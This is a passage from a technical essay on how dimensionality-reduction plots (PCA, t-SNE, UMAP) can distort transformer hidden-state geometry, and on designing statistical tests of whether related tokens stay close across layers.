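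Real token vectors come close to being equally far apart. Vectors of equal length at right angles to each other are all the same distance apart, and in many of the models that Guha examined, almost every pair of embeddings is close to a right angle. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) cites a proof that any method of plotting data in a fixed, small number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs. The choice of method only determines what kind of error the plot contains.

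### PCA keeps the widest directions

An earlier section used PCA to find dominant directions and delete them. A PCA plot does the opposite, keeping the first two components and discarding the rest. After subtracting the mean μ from every vector, PCA looks for the direction p of length 1 along which the n tokens vary most:

maximise (1/n) Σ ((x_i − μ) · p)²

This gives the first axis. The second axis is the direction of greatest variance at a right angle to the first. Each token's coordinates in the plot are its components along these two axes, so the plot is like a shadow of the cloud on a flat sheet. PCA has no settings to tune, and its result doesn't depend on chance.

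Pythagoras's theorem then gives

(true distance)² = (distance in the plot)² + (distance in the discarded directions)²

so a distance in the plot can never exceed the true one. Two tokens that are 5 apart in the plot are at least 5 apart in the full space, while two that are 0.1 apart in the plot could be any distance apart. (This assumes that both axes have the same scale, which plotting software doesn't always ensure.) If we rescale the vectors to length 1 first, a plotted distance D also limits the cosine similarity to at most 1 − D²/2. Two tokens that are 1 apart in the plot then have a cosine of 0.5 or less.

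Even with this guarantee, the plot can rank distances wrongly. Suppose "Paris" and "London" are 3 apart in the plot and identical in the discarded directions, while "Paris" and "spoon" are 1 apart in the plot and 6 apart in the discarded directions. The true distances are 3 and about 6.1, so "London" is closer to "Paris", even though the plot places "spoon" at a third of London's distance.

The share of variance that the two axes explain equals the share of the average squared distance between tokens that the plot keeps, so we can use it to work out how much is missing. If the hidden states varied equally in all 768 directions, the plot would keep only 2/768, or 0.26%, of the average squared distance.

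A plot can capture a high share of the variance and still be uninformative. In the made-up layer used earlier, where the rogue dimension is either 60 or 10, that dimension becomes PCA's first axis and explains 45% of the variance. The plot would show two neat groups 50 units apart, with the unrelated pair in one group and the related pair split between the two.

An empty gap between two groups in a PCA plot also exists in the full space. But a group that looks compact may be widely spread in the discarded directions, and groups that are separate in the full space can overlap in the plot. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers widely use PCA to identify clusters, even though visualisation studies rate t-SNE and UMAP as better for this.

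### t-SNE keeps neighbours together

t-SNE turns distances into neighbour weights, then arranges points on a page so that their weights match. For token i, the weight of token j is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²), summing over all other tokens k

where d_ij is the distance between i and j. A setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count, fixes the width σ_i separately for each token. In a sparse region σ_i is large and in a dense region it is small, so a tight group and a loose one can end up about the same size on the page.

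t-SNE averages the weights in the two directions and divides by the number of tokens, which gives one number P_ij per pair. On the page, the corresponding number Q_ij is proportional to 1/(1 + D_ij²), where D_ij is the distance between the two points in the plot. The method then moves the points to reduce

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij)

Close neighbours have a large P_ij, so separating them in the plot adds a lot to this sum. For distant pairs P_ij is almost zero, so getting the relative distances between clusters wrong adds little. *A Critical Analysis* found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters in these plots anyway. The search also ends at a local minimum, so a different starting arrangement can produce a different plot.

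Bergam and colleagues point out that adding the same amount C to every squared distance doesn't change the possible plots, which matters a great deal for comparing layers. Every exponential in the formula for p(j|i) shrinks by the same factor, which cancels, so the weights stay the same.

In the earlier example of a word part plus a context part, increasing the context part's length from 0.5 to 3 adds 17.5 to every squared distance. Given the same starting positions and perplexity, t-SNE would therefore plot the two layers identically, even though two occurrences of a word end up six times farther apart. A reader comparing the plots would conclude that context had changed nothing.

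The order of each token's neighbours hasn't changed either, so in this case the plots are a fair guide to which tokens are nearest, though they can't show how near those tokens are.

Bergam and colleagues use the same property to prove that strongly separated and barely separated clusters can give the same plot. To demonstrate this, they started with measurements of 2,638 cells and built an artificial dataset that has much weaker clusters but an almost indistinguishable t-SNE plot.

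They also prove that any plot t-SNE can produce could have come from points that are almost equally far apart. They got strikingly different plots by changing the distances among 200 equidistant points by about 1% or less. They chose these changes deliberately, so the demonstration doesn't show how often plots of ordinary data mislead. But it is relevant here because many token vectors are also nearly equidistant.

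In t-SNE, outliers cause the opposite problem to the one they cause in PCA, because no t-SNE plot can show one point as far away from all the rest. In experiments, distant outliers often landed inside ordinary clusters. A single point in the middle of the data can also distort the plot. When Bergam and colleagues added one at the mean of a dataset with two clusters, the clusters disappeared. In high dimensions, random points are about 1.41 times as far from each other as from their common mean, so the added point becomes a close neighbour of all of them.

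### UMAP draws a graph of nearest neighbours

UMAP begins by listing each token's k nearest neighbours, 15 by default. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, give neighbour j of token i the weight

w(j|i) = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)

Here ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σ_i is the value that makes the k weights add up to log₂ k, which is 3.9 for 15 neighbours. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, whether it is closely related to i or just the least distant of many unrelated tokens.

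Two tokens can give each other different weights, so UMAP combines them as w(j|i) + w(i|j) − w(j|i) × w(i|j). Weights of 0.6 and 0.3, for example, become 0.72. The result is a graph in which each link has a strength w. UMAP makes a first layout from the graph, then pulls linked points together and pushes randomly chosen points apart. This reduces

Σ [w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))]

where v is close to 1 for points that are close in the plot and near 0 for distant ones. The first term penalises neighbours that end up apart, and the second penalises unlinked tokens that end up together.

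Like t-SNE, UMAP can hide a change in closeness. If every distance d becomes αd + β, subtracting ρ_i removes β and dividing by σ_i cancels α, so the graph stays the same. In the earlier example where a layer adds one shared vector to every token, every cosine distance shrinks to a tenth, and UMAP would use the same graph before and after that layer. This kind of anisotropy therefore doesn't affect the plot, but the plot also can't show whether tokens have converged.

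Two settings affect how clustered the result looks. A small k tends to break the cloud into many small pieces. McInnes and colleagues call the other setting, the minimum distance, "essentially aesthetic"; it limits how tightly points can pack together. They also warn that UMAP can find structure in noise. They advise care with fewer than 500 points, because the algorithm's approximations work less well on small datasets. A plot of 40 hand-picked words has far fewer.

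### Do these methods mislead on real data?

The best argument for t-SNE is a set of proofs that clusters in the data also appear as clusters in the plot if they are round and far enough apart. Bergam and colleagues summarise these proofs. Users of these methods add that exploring data doesn't require exact distances, as long as the plot preserves the clusters.

Critics have evidence that real data often doesn't meet the conditions. Bergam and colleagues report that Yang and others (2021) found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. Chari and Pachter (2023) studied gene activity in single cells and argued that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable for exploring data, because their plots were highly distorted and often misrepresented both neighbourhoods and clusters.

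These positions conflict less than they seem to. The proofs show that if the data has clear clusters, the plot will have them too. They don't show that clusters in a plot mean the data has clusters, which is what someone looking at the plot has to infer.

The stability of UMAP plots varies widely between datasets, and a stable plot can still mislead. On a dataset of one million cells, McInnes and colleagues found that UMAP plots made from 5% of the data agreed with the full plot better than t-SNE's did at any sample size. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP repeatedly on 31 datasets with default settings, up to 1,000 times each. On one dataset of circles, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On random points from a single round cloud, the runs were almost identical, but they all showed the same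 dense and empty regions, which were just noise in the sample, so rerunning UMAP with a new seed would not have exposed the error.

Such errors have consequences outside machine learning. Nylund and colleagues describe a genome study whose UMAP plot, coloured by participants' self-reported race, appeared to show sharply separate groups. Critics objected that the figure falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

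### Errors that arise when plotting several layers

To follow tokens through a model, researchers usually draw one panel per layer. If they fit PCA separately for each layer, the axes change between panels. The sign of each axis is arbitrary, so a token can appear on the left in one panel and on the right in the next even if its hidden state hasn't changed. When two components explain similar amounts of variance, they can also switch order or mix.

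In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the leading directions of GPT-2 medium's hidden states turn slightly from each layer to the next, and these turns add up over the model's 24 layers.

Plotting software also tends to stretch each panel to fill its frame. If all distances halve from one layer to the next, the two panels look the same. Rotating and flipping the panels to match each other is reasonable, but the standard method, Procrustes alignment, also rescales them, which would remove any real contraction.

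Fitting one projection to all layers together avoids these changes but has another problem. Suppose the hidden states within each layer have a standard deviation of 1 along all 768 coordinates, and the means of two layers are 20 apart. The difference between layers accounts for only 12% of the total variance, but it lies along a single direction, and no other direction explains more than about 0.1%. The first axis will therefore show the layer number, whatever the tokens mean. Sarfati and colleagues found that positions from different layers form distinct clusters. Subtracting each layer's mean before the joint fit removes the difference between the means, though layers with longer vectors can still dominate the axes.

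The very long vector at the first position can ruin a PCA plot by itself. Suppose a text has 512 tokens whose vectors are at right angles to each other, and the first has length 100 while the others have length 1. The first axis then points along the long vector. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, the other 511 tokens lie within about 1.4 millimetres of one another, because projecting points onto the plot can't increase the distances between them.

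#### Smooth paths through the layers

Another kind of plot joins one token's positions in successive layers with a line. A smooth curve looks like evidence of orderly processing, but randomness can produce one too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied paths made of independent random steps. For a long path in a space with far more dimensions than steps, component k explains a share of

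6 / (π²k²)

of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. After step t out of n, the path's position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1.

If every layer added a completely unrelated vector, a PCA of one token's path through the layers would still show a smooth arc. For a path through 24 points with equally long steps at right angles to each other, the first two components explain 61% and 15% of the variance, or 76% together, which is about the same as for a much longer path. Real layers add vectors of different lengths, which changes the exact shape. If the steps share a drift, the first axis shows the drift, and the remaining components behave like those of a random walk.

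Sarfati and colleagues ran more informative controls. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and followed the last token of each through GPT-2 medium, using fixed axes computed from all the chunks. The paths formed a tight bundle. Sequences of random tokens followed a similar path nearby, so the shared route depends little on whether the text makes sense. When the model's weights were random, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, which suggests that training bends them.

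#### Choosing the words and the view

A two-dimensional plot can show a small set of words perfectly separated into two groups, even if the groups were assigned by coin toss. In a space of 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 40 words into any two groups, as long as no word's vector is an exact linear combination of the others. A plot with one axis perpendicular to that boundary would show the separation.

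PCA, t-SNE and UMAP don't use the labels, so they don't look for a direction that separates the groups. But people who try many layers, axes, seeds and word lists and publish the clearest plot are searching for one by hand. Take three animals and three tools. If their positions have nothing to do with meaning, a given axis still has a 10% chance of putting all the animals on one side and all the tools on the other. With two axes in each of 12 layers, the chance of at least one perfect split would be 92% if the 24 axes were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 10%.

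### The ICLR plots of GPT-2 and LLaMA

The ICLR Blogposts article on latent-space geometry shows how these choices affect a published result. Its plots use text from books from before 1919. The GPT-2 plots use 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, and the LLaMA-7B plots use 64 texts of 2,048 tokens. The main finding is that attention and the MLPs add vectors that occupy separate regions in the middle layers.

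The article identifies its first model as GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but numbers its blocks from 0 to 11. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has 12, so the findings reported for GPT-2 Large probably describe that model instead.

The PCA plots skip mean-centring "to preserve the position of the origin", which can waste the first axis. For unit-length vectors, the first axis of an uncentred PCA captures at least as much of the total squared length as the direction of the mean does, and that share is at least the random-pair baseline. Timkey and van Schijndel measured a baseline of 0.885 in GPT-2's last layer, so the first axis there would capture at least 88.5% and mostly show what all the tokens have in common. Centring the vectors and marking the origin on the plot would preserve the same information without wasting the first axis.

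The article treats vector length more carefully. It omits the first token from most plots, and it rescales vectors to length 1 when it shows all layers together, because the long vectors of the late layers would otherwise hide everything else. These plots show a clear progression from layer to layer, but a joint fit would show one for any model whose layer means differ, so the progression doesn't indicate whether particular tokens stay close.

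Each point in the PCA plots of attention and MLP vectors is an average over all the texts at one position. Averaging 128 unrelated vectors reduces their spread by a factor of about 11. Suppose the two kinds of vector had centres 1 apart and a standard deviation of 2 along the line between them. The individual vectors would overlap heavily, but their averages would have a standard deviation of 0.18 and look separate.

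The UMAP plots don't have this weakness. They show 500,000 individual vectors, using a projection fitted to 100,000 others with cosine distance. The same separation appeared in every run, so it probably reflects neighbourhoods in the full space. Counting how many of each attention vector's nearest neighbours in that space are also attention vectors would test this without a plot. However, the finding concerns the vectors that layers add, and the plots don't mark which tokens are related.

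In an appendix, the article examines how stable the UMAP plots are. Some runs for LLaMA contained distant outliers that squeezed all the other points into a small area, and a full day of trying different settings didn't eliminate them. The outliers came from table symbols in one text and from a single full stop in another. They lay almost on top of each other in the plot, but in the full space the full stop and one of the table symbols were nearly at a right angle, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08.

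### Do separate clusters form by the last layer?

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) collected about 1,800 hidden states per layer from Wikipedia text and plotted them for GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1B at the start, one third of the way through, two thirds of the way through, and at the end of each model. In the UMAP plots, the states begin as a diffuse cloud without visible structure and end as sharp, well-separated clusters. Mabrok interprets this as structure forming gradually through the layers.

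The first stage, where the plot supposedly has no structure, is the least convincing. Before the first layer, the nearest neighbours of many tokens are already related words, as earlier sections described. Pythia also adds no position vectors, so all occurrences of a token such as "the" start at exactly the same point, which is the tightest cluster possible.

The paper doesn't report the UMAP settings, the number of runs or a test for clusters in the full space. Fitting UMAP separately to each layer also makes it hard to compare how separated the groups are across layers, because UMAP adjusts to each layer's scale. A change from a cloud to islands could mean that the tokens' neighbours changed, but it doesn't show that the groups moved farther apart.

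Mabrok also plotted the final states with spectral embedding, another method based on a graph of neighbours. The points fell along a parabolic arc, and the model's certainty changed smoothly from one end to the other. Spectral embedding produces such an arc whenever one gradual change dominates the data. For points along a chain, its first two coordinates are the same cosines as in a random walk, so the second is a function of the first. So the same hidden states can look like islands in one plot and a continuous curve in another. The paper estimates that the final states vary in about 11 to 17 directions locally, too many for either plot to show faithfully.

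Mabrok says that the clusters correspond to semantic and syntactic categories, and roughly to regions where the model predicts the same next token. But the published plots are coloured only by the model's certainty, measured by the entropy of the prediction or by the gap between the two highest scores. Confident predictions tend to lie inside clusters and uncertain ones between them.

That pattern would fit grouping by the next token better than grouping by meaning. But the paper's own numbers make clearly separated islands, one for each next token, unlikely. Between 40% and 51% of positions have a gap below 0.5, which means the most likely token is less than 1.65 times as likely as the second. Nearly half of the hidden states are therefore close to a border between two predictions, where a plot with wide empty spaces would have few points. The HDBSCAN analysis in the full space, described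 earlier, also left about half of the tokens outside any cluster.

The plots suggest that the arrangement of tokens changes with depth, and other evidence supports this, but the plots don't establish that the cloud of tokens turns into separate clusters.

### Checks that make a plot more useful

For PCA, the first number to report is the variance explained by the two axes. Deleting a few coordinates or tokens and redrawing the plot is a useful check on whether they account for most of that variance.

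t-SNE and UMAP have no equivalent figure, but trustworthiness and continuity measure errors in the neighbourhoods for all three methods. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are tokens that are close in the plot but not in the full space:

trustworthiness = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r(i, j) − k)

The sum covers every pair of tokens i and j where j is among i's k nearest neighbours in the plot but not in the full space, and r(i, j) is j's rank among i's neighbours in the full space. Continuity uses the same formula with the plot and the full space swapped, so it penalises true neighbours that the plot separates.

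A plot can have a high trustworthiness score and still show distant tokens as neighbours. With 1,000 tokens and k = 10, trustworthiness is still 0.95 if one of each token's ten neighbours in the plot is really its 500th nearest among the hidden states. If all ten neighbours are random, it is about 0.50, so a value of 0.7 is less than halfway from random to perfect. Because the score is an average, it can also hide the fact that one group of tokens, such as function words, has far more false neighbours than the rest.

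Repeating the plot with several seeds and several values of k or perplexity shows which features depend on chance or on a setting. Stable plots can still display noise, so Nylund and colleagues recommend also changing the data, by adding a little noise or leaving out some points. Across their datasets, adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the spurious patterns and had little effect on the quality scores. They align the resulting plots and take each point's median position, or show several plots side by side.

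Shuffling the labels tests whether an apparent grouping could be a coincidence. The researcher leaves the points in place, reassigns their colours at random many times, and counts how often each token's nearest points share its colour in the real and shuffled plots. If animals and tools mix about as much in both, the plot provides no evidence that the model separates them. The comparison is fair only if the researcher chose the words, layer and settings beforehand, or repeats the search for them with every shuffle.

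Shuffling the colours leaves the points where they are, so it can't show whether the islands themselves are real. To test that, one can shuffle each coordinate separately across the tokens, which keeps every coordinate's range of values but destroys the relations between coordinates. If islands still appear in the UMAP plot, they come from the method or from a single extreme coordinate.

The most direct way to check the plot is to choose a few tokens in advance and list the ten nearest neighbours of each in the full space, after the corrections described earlier. One can then draw a line in the plot from each token to those neighbours. Short lines mean that the plot is a reasonable guide around those tokens. If the lines from "Paris" to "London" and "Rome" run across the page, the projection has wrongly placed them far apart.

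## How should one test whether related tokens stay close?

Anyone who can run an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download) can test whether related tokens stay close, using about 100 words and a few sentence templates. The researcher should choose the words, templates and corrections before looking at results, because trying many versions and keeping the clearest one can produce a pattern by chance.

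### What to measure

Take a related pair, such as "horse" and "cow", and a third word, such as "bowl", that resembles "cow" in frequency, length and grammar but has little to do with horses. Then check in each layer whether "horse" is more similar to "cow" than to "bowl". Over many such comparisons,

P(l) = share of comparisons in which s_l(a, b) > s_l(a, c)

where a is the anchor ("horse"), b is its related word, c is the matched unrelated word, and s_l is their similarity in layer l. A tie counts as half. If relatedness makes no difference, P is about 0.5, and if the related word always wins, P is 1.

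P depends only on which of two similarities is larger, so a general rise that keeps their order doesn't affect it. In the earlier example where a shared vector turns every cosine s into (s + 9)/10, the average cosine of related pairs jumps while P stays the same. But a rogue dimension can change the order, so the vectors still need correcting first. Standardisation is a reasonable default, since it worked best overall for Timkey and van Schijndel. The means and standard deviations should come from a few hundred nouns that aren't in the test, placed in the same templates.

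Once P reaches 1, it can't rise any further even if related words keep moving closer, so it helps to also report the gap between the average related and average unrelated similarity, divided by the standard deviation of the unrelated similarities. A high P also doesn't mean that two related words are nearest neighbours. With a P of 0.99 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 500 tokens would still be closer to "horse" than "cow" is.

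| Result | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Staying close | P is above 0.5 in every layer and changes from its value in the embeddings by less than a margin chosen in advance, such as 0.1 |
| Diverging | P falls towards 0.5 |
| Converging | P, or the standardised gap, rises |
| Regrouping | P falls for pairs with related meanings and rises for pairs of another kind, such as words with the same likely next word |

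Tokens can also regroup in a milder way that leaves P unchanged. "Cow" could stay closer to "horse" than "bowl" is while the words nearest to "horse" change completely, so neighbour overlap between layers is worth reporting too. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the last hidden states of 2,048 web texts in 24 open-weight models and found that nearest neighbours tend to change from layer to layer. For one text about ice climbing, the ten nearest neighbours in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B included none of the ten in layer 30.

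### Building the word lists

Fifty related pairs give 50 anchors and 50 targets. One can sort the targets into ten blocks of five so that the targets in each block match one another. Each anchor then has one related target and four unrelated ones from the same block, which makes 200 comparisons.

Frequency is the most important property to match. Schiekiera and colleagues split their nouns into three groups by frequency and found that the correlation between hidden states and the model's forced choices rose from 0.37 for the rarest group to 0.47 for the most frequent. They took their frequencies from SUBTLEX-US, a word list based on film and television subtitles. The same list would work here.

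The targets in a block should have the same number of tokens, counted with the tested model's tokeniser and including the space before the word. They should also be the same part of speech. Many English nouns can be used as verbs, so Osman and colleagues kept only words that their software tagged as nouns in at least 80% of occurrences.

Tests need to control for spelling because related words often share letters or whole tokens. Otherwise, closeness may reflect spelling rather than meaning. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models trained only on pictures place written words near words with similar meanings. One of its lists pairs each anchor word, such as "torch", with a synonym ("flashlight") and a word one letter away ("touch"). For the model DINOv3-L, the similarly spelled word was among the anchor's ten nearest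 neighbours 82% of the time, and the synonym only 1.3% of the time.

Language models take tokens rather than letters as input, so the effect should be much weaker in them. Still, it is easy to exclude pairs that share a token or a stem and to check that related pairs have no more letters in common than unrelated ones, as Gjølbye and colleagues did.

Someone who hasn't seen the results should also check every block for accidental relations, such as "bread" and "bowl". Each list should contain only one kind of relation. If half the pairs are like "cat" and "rat" and the other half like "cat" and "meow", P could stay the same while one kind of pair diverges and the other converges.

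### Choosing the sentences

Every test word goes into the same templates, such as "They talked about the ___ because it was very" and "Nobody had mentioned the ___ until it was". Five to ten templates are enough to show whether the result depends on one sentence. The gap comes several words into the sentence to keep the test words away from the first position, where the vector has an extremely large norm. Since the test words in a block have the same number of tokens, their last tokens are at the same position in each template.

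For each template, compute the similarity of the two words in that template, then average these similarities:

s_l(a, b) = average over templates t of cos(z_l(a, t), z_l(b, t))

where z_l(a, t) is the corrected hidden state at the last token of word a in template t. The words in a template share all the preceding text, and the correction removes what that text adds equally to each of them.

Averaging the vectors over templates before taking the cosine would measure something different, because the averages can be close even if individual occurrences are far apart. When Schiekiera and colleagues averaged over sentences, the best layer changed and the result depended more on the standard of comparison. The layer-by-layer curves for their different standards had an average correlation of 0.85 with fixed prompts, but 0.37 with averaged sentences.

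A stricter version of the test compares "horse" in one template with "cow" in another. If P is high within templates but near 0.5 across them, the two words are close only when their contexts are the same.

Function words are harder to test because no gap in an ordinary sentence fits both "of" and "time". A template that quotes the word, such as "The next word on the list was", accepts both. But a quoted "of" doesn't have its usual grammatical function, so this template would test how the model represents the word when someone mentions it. Natural sentences would test its normal use, but their contexts would match less closely.

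### Before or after normalisation?

Both Schiekiera et al. and Wolfram and Schein read the residual stream at the end of each layer, before the next normalisation. This is a sensible default because each layer has only one such vector, whereas attention and the MLP each receive a copy normalised with different learned weights.

The choice matters less after standardisation, which cancels the normalisation step's learned weights and offsets. The step still divides each vector by its own length or spread, but this makes little difference if all the vectors are about equally long.

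For GPT-2 and LLaMA models, the Hugging Face software normally applies the final normalisation to the last hidden state it returns, but not to the earlier ones. This difference alone can cause a sudden change at the last layer of a plot.

### Permuting words instead of pairs

A sample of 100 words gives 4,950 pairs but only 100 independent items. If "cat" has an unusual vector, it affects all 99 pairs that include it. As an extreme case, suppose each pair's similarity is the sum of two numbers, one for each word. The true standard error of the average similarity is then about ten times what a formula for 4,950 independent pairs gives.

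Wolfram and Schein had a similar problem when they tested whether layers at matching depths in two models are more alike than other layers. A t-test that treated every pair of layers as independent gave p-values of at most 0.0000008. A method that preserved the dependence between nearby layers gave p-values of at most 0.00484. The conclusion still held, but the evidence for it was much weaker than the t-test suggested.

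The Mantel test, published by Nathan Mantel in 1967, accounts for dependence between pairs by shuffling words. It compares two tables with the same rows and columns, here one of similarities between words and one that records which words are related. Shuffling the words in one table, with each word's row and column moving together, breaks the connection between the tables but keeps each word's similarities together.

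In the block design, this means shuffling the five targets of each block among the five anchors. "Horse" might get "bowl" as its supposed partner, while "cup" gets "cow". After each shuffle we compute P again, and after K shuffles the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with P at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use this formula to compare neural networks. Adding 1 includes the real arrangement among the possible ones, so p is never zero. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.0001.

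Shuffling within blocks is important because the method assumes that the items are interchangeable when there is no effect. *Inferential Structure Determination of Chromosomes from Single-Cell Hi-C Data* cites work by Guillot and colleagues showing that unrestricted shuffling can make p-values too small, because it destroys structure that a table has even without an effect. Word frequency can create such structure. If common words lie near each other and related words tend to be about equally common, shuffling all 50 targets freely would produce a low p-value even if meaning played no part.

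The test also has to keep all the sentences for one word together. *Drivers of gut microbiome variation within and between groups*, a study of wild primates in Madagascar, likewise kept repeated samples from each animal together.

The p-value only shows whether related words are closer than matched ones among these 100 words. To estimate how much P would vary with other words, the researcher can resample whole blocks many times and recompute P, or the difference in P between two layers. Ten blocks are few for this estimate, so showing that P changes by less than 0.1 probably requires several hundred words. A large p-value for the change between two layers is not enough to show this, since a small study can easily miss a real change.

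### Correcting for many layers

Testing each layer of a 32-layer model separately gives 32 chances of a false positive. If relatedness had no effect and the layers were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, which lowers this probability, but it remains far above 5%.

Gröger and colleagues solve this by applying each shuffle to all layers at once and keeping only the highest score. A layer's real score then has to be high relative to the distribution of these maximums. This automatically accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers, because a shuffle affects their scores in similar ways. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure.

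The method can mislead if some layers have a higher chance level than others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the layers with the highest chance level then determine the threshold, which can reverse a trend with model size. P avoids most of this problem because its average over shuffles is exactly 0.5 in every layer. Its spread can still differ between layers, so it is better to subtract 0.5 from each P and divide by that layer's standard deviation over the shuffles before taking the maximum.

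This correction applies to claims that related words are closer in at least one layer, or claims about which layers show the effect. It isn't needed for the claim that they are closer in *every* layer, because each layer must then pass its own test. Wolfram and Schein used the same reasoning when they reported the largest p-value over all pairs of models.

### Controls

| Control | What it can rule out |
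|---|---|
| The embeddings | that the layers created a closeness that was there from the start |
| The model with all weights random | that the closeness comes from shared tokens, position or the architecture |
| Trained embeddings followed by layers with random weights | that the layers preserve closeness only because the residual stream carries the embeddings along |
| Shuffled labels within blocks | that the same P could arise from any pairing of these words |
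| A second measure, such as neighbour overlap | that the result depends on cosine similarity |
| Pairs that should obviously be close, such as "road" and "roads" | that a low P comes from an error in the code |

Schiekiera and colleagues left out the embeddings because they wanted to study the effect of context. A test of whether words *stay* close must include the embeddings, since they are the starting point.

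A less common but especially relevant control keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes the layers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so related words could remain close even if the layers did nothing useful. If P is just as high with random layers, what the trained layers learned does not explain it. The random layers should add vectors of about the same length as the trained ones do, because layers that add very little would preserve the embeddings whatever their weights.

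An untrained network can also score above the theoretical chance level. Gjølbye and colleagues measured what fraction of a noun's ten nearest neighbours belong to its category, out of six categories. If the categories were equal in size, random neighbours would give 0.16, but an untrained network reached 0.18. The 0.19 they found for a small trained model is therefore no evidence that the model groups words by meaning, though the 0.31 they found for the largest model is evidence that it does.

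Neighbour overlap is a better choice for the second measure than a measure over all pairs such as linear CKA, whose chance level depends on the number of coordinates. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap.

### Exchanging hidden states

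Everything so far is about distances, but two close vectors can still lead to different outputs. A more direct test is to replace one word's hidden state with another's. For example, one could run "They talked about the horse because it was very" through the model, replace the hidden state at "horse" after one layer with the state at "cow" from the same sentence about a cow, and run the remaining layers. One could then repeat this with "bowl" in place of "cow". If the remaining layers process related words similarly, the "cow" state should change the prediction less than the "bowl" state.

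Scott and colleagues swapped the states of one word between two contexts, such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". As with their "pen" sentences, the two states at "bank" are identical, so swapping them can't change anything. Swapping the states of two different words in the same template avoids this problem.

Where we read the prediction matters just as much. In a decoder, the test is useless at the exchanged word itself. All earlier positions have the same states in both sentences, so once the state for "cow" replaces the one for "horse", the rest of the computation at that position is exactly the one for "cow", and the prediction is the same whichever layer we choose. We have to read the prediction at a later position, such as "very", which depends on the exchanged state only through attention in the remaining layers.

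We measure the size of the change as the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the exchange. We then compute the share of comparisons in which the related word causes the smaller change. Like P, this share has a chance level of 0.5, and we use the same shuffling test. Testing all 32 layers with five templates takes 40,000 short runs (50 anchors × 5 targets × 5 templates × 32 layers), or 10,000 if we test every fourth layer.

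A smaller change for "cow" could simply mean that its state was closer, so that the exchange moved the vector less. To check this, move the state at "horse" towards "bowl", but only as far as "cow" is:

h′ = h_horse + (‖h_cow − h_horse‖ / ‖h_bowl − h_horse‖) × (h_bowl − h_horse)

If this changes the prediction as much as the exchange with "cow" does, distance explains the result. If it changes the prediction more, the direction of the difference between "horse" and "cow" also matters.

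Even then, the test supports only a modest conclusion. After the exchange, later positions combine information from "horse", gathered in earlier layers, with information from "cow", a mixture that never occurs when the model processes ordinary text. In the last layers, both exchanges have almost no effect because little or no attention remains to carry the change to later positions, so comparing them is not very informative. The result also depends on the template, since a horse and a cow may be interchangeable before "because it was very" but not before "won the race".

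Most importantly, the exchange doesn't show that closeness itself causes similar outputs. "Horse" and "cow" may share features that later layers use, and those features could produce both the small distance and the similar predictions. To test whether closeness has an effect of its own, a researcher would have to change the distance without changing those features, which requires knowing what they are.

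### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers and a single block of five pairs, which is far too small for a real study but can be checked by hand. The pairs, with the anchor first and its related target second, are "horse" and "cow", "cup" and "bowl", "shirt" and "coat", "river" and "lake", and "bread" and "rice". We assume that the targets match in frequency and number of tokens, and that standardising the vectors doesn't change the order of the similarities, so raw cosines are enough.

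These are the cosines in layer 2, averaged over templates:

| Layer 2 | cow | bowl | coat | lake | rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | **0.52** | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| cup | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| shirt | 0.13 | 0.15 | **0.58** | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| river | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 | **0.54** | 0.13 |
| bread | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.11 | **0.51** |

And these are the cosines in layer 28:

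| Layer 28 | cow | bowl | coat | lake | rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | **0.91** | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| cup | 0.93 | **0.90** | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| shirt | 0.90 | 0.94 | **0.92** | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| river | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 | **0.90** | 0.89 |
| bread | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | **0.92** |

The average cosine of the related pairs, in bold, rises from 0.54 to 0.91, and the cosine of each of the five pairs rises by at least 0.34. Someone who looked only at these pairs would conclude that related words converge.

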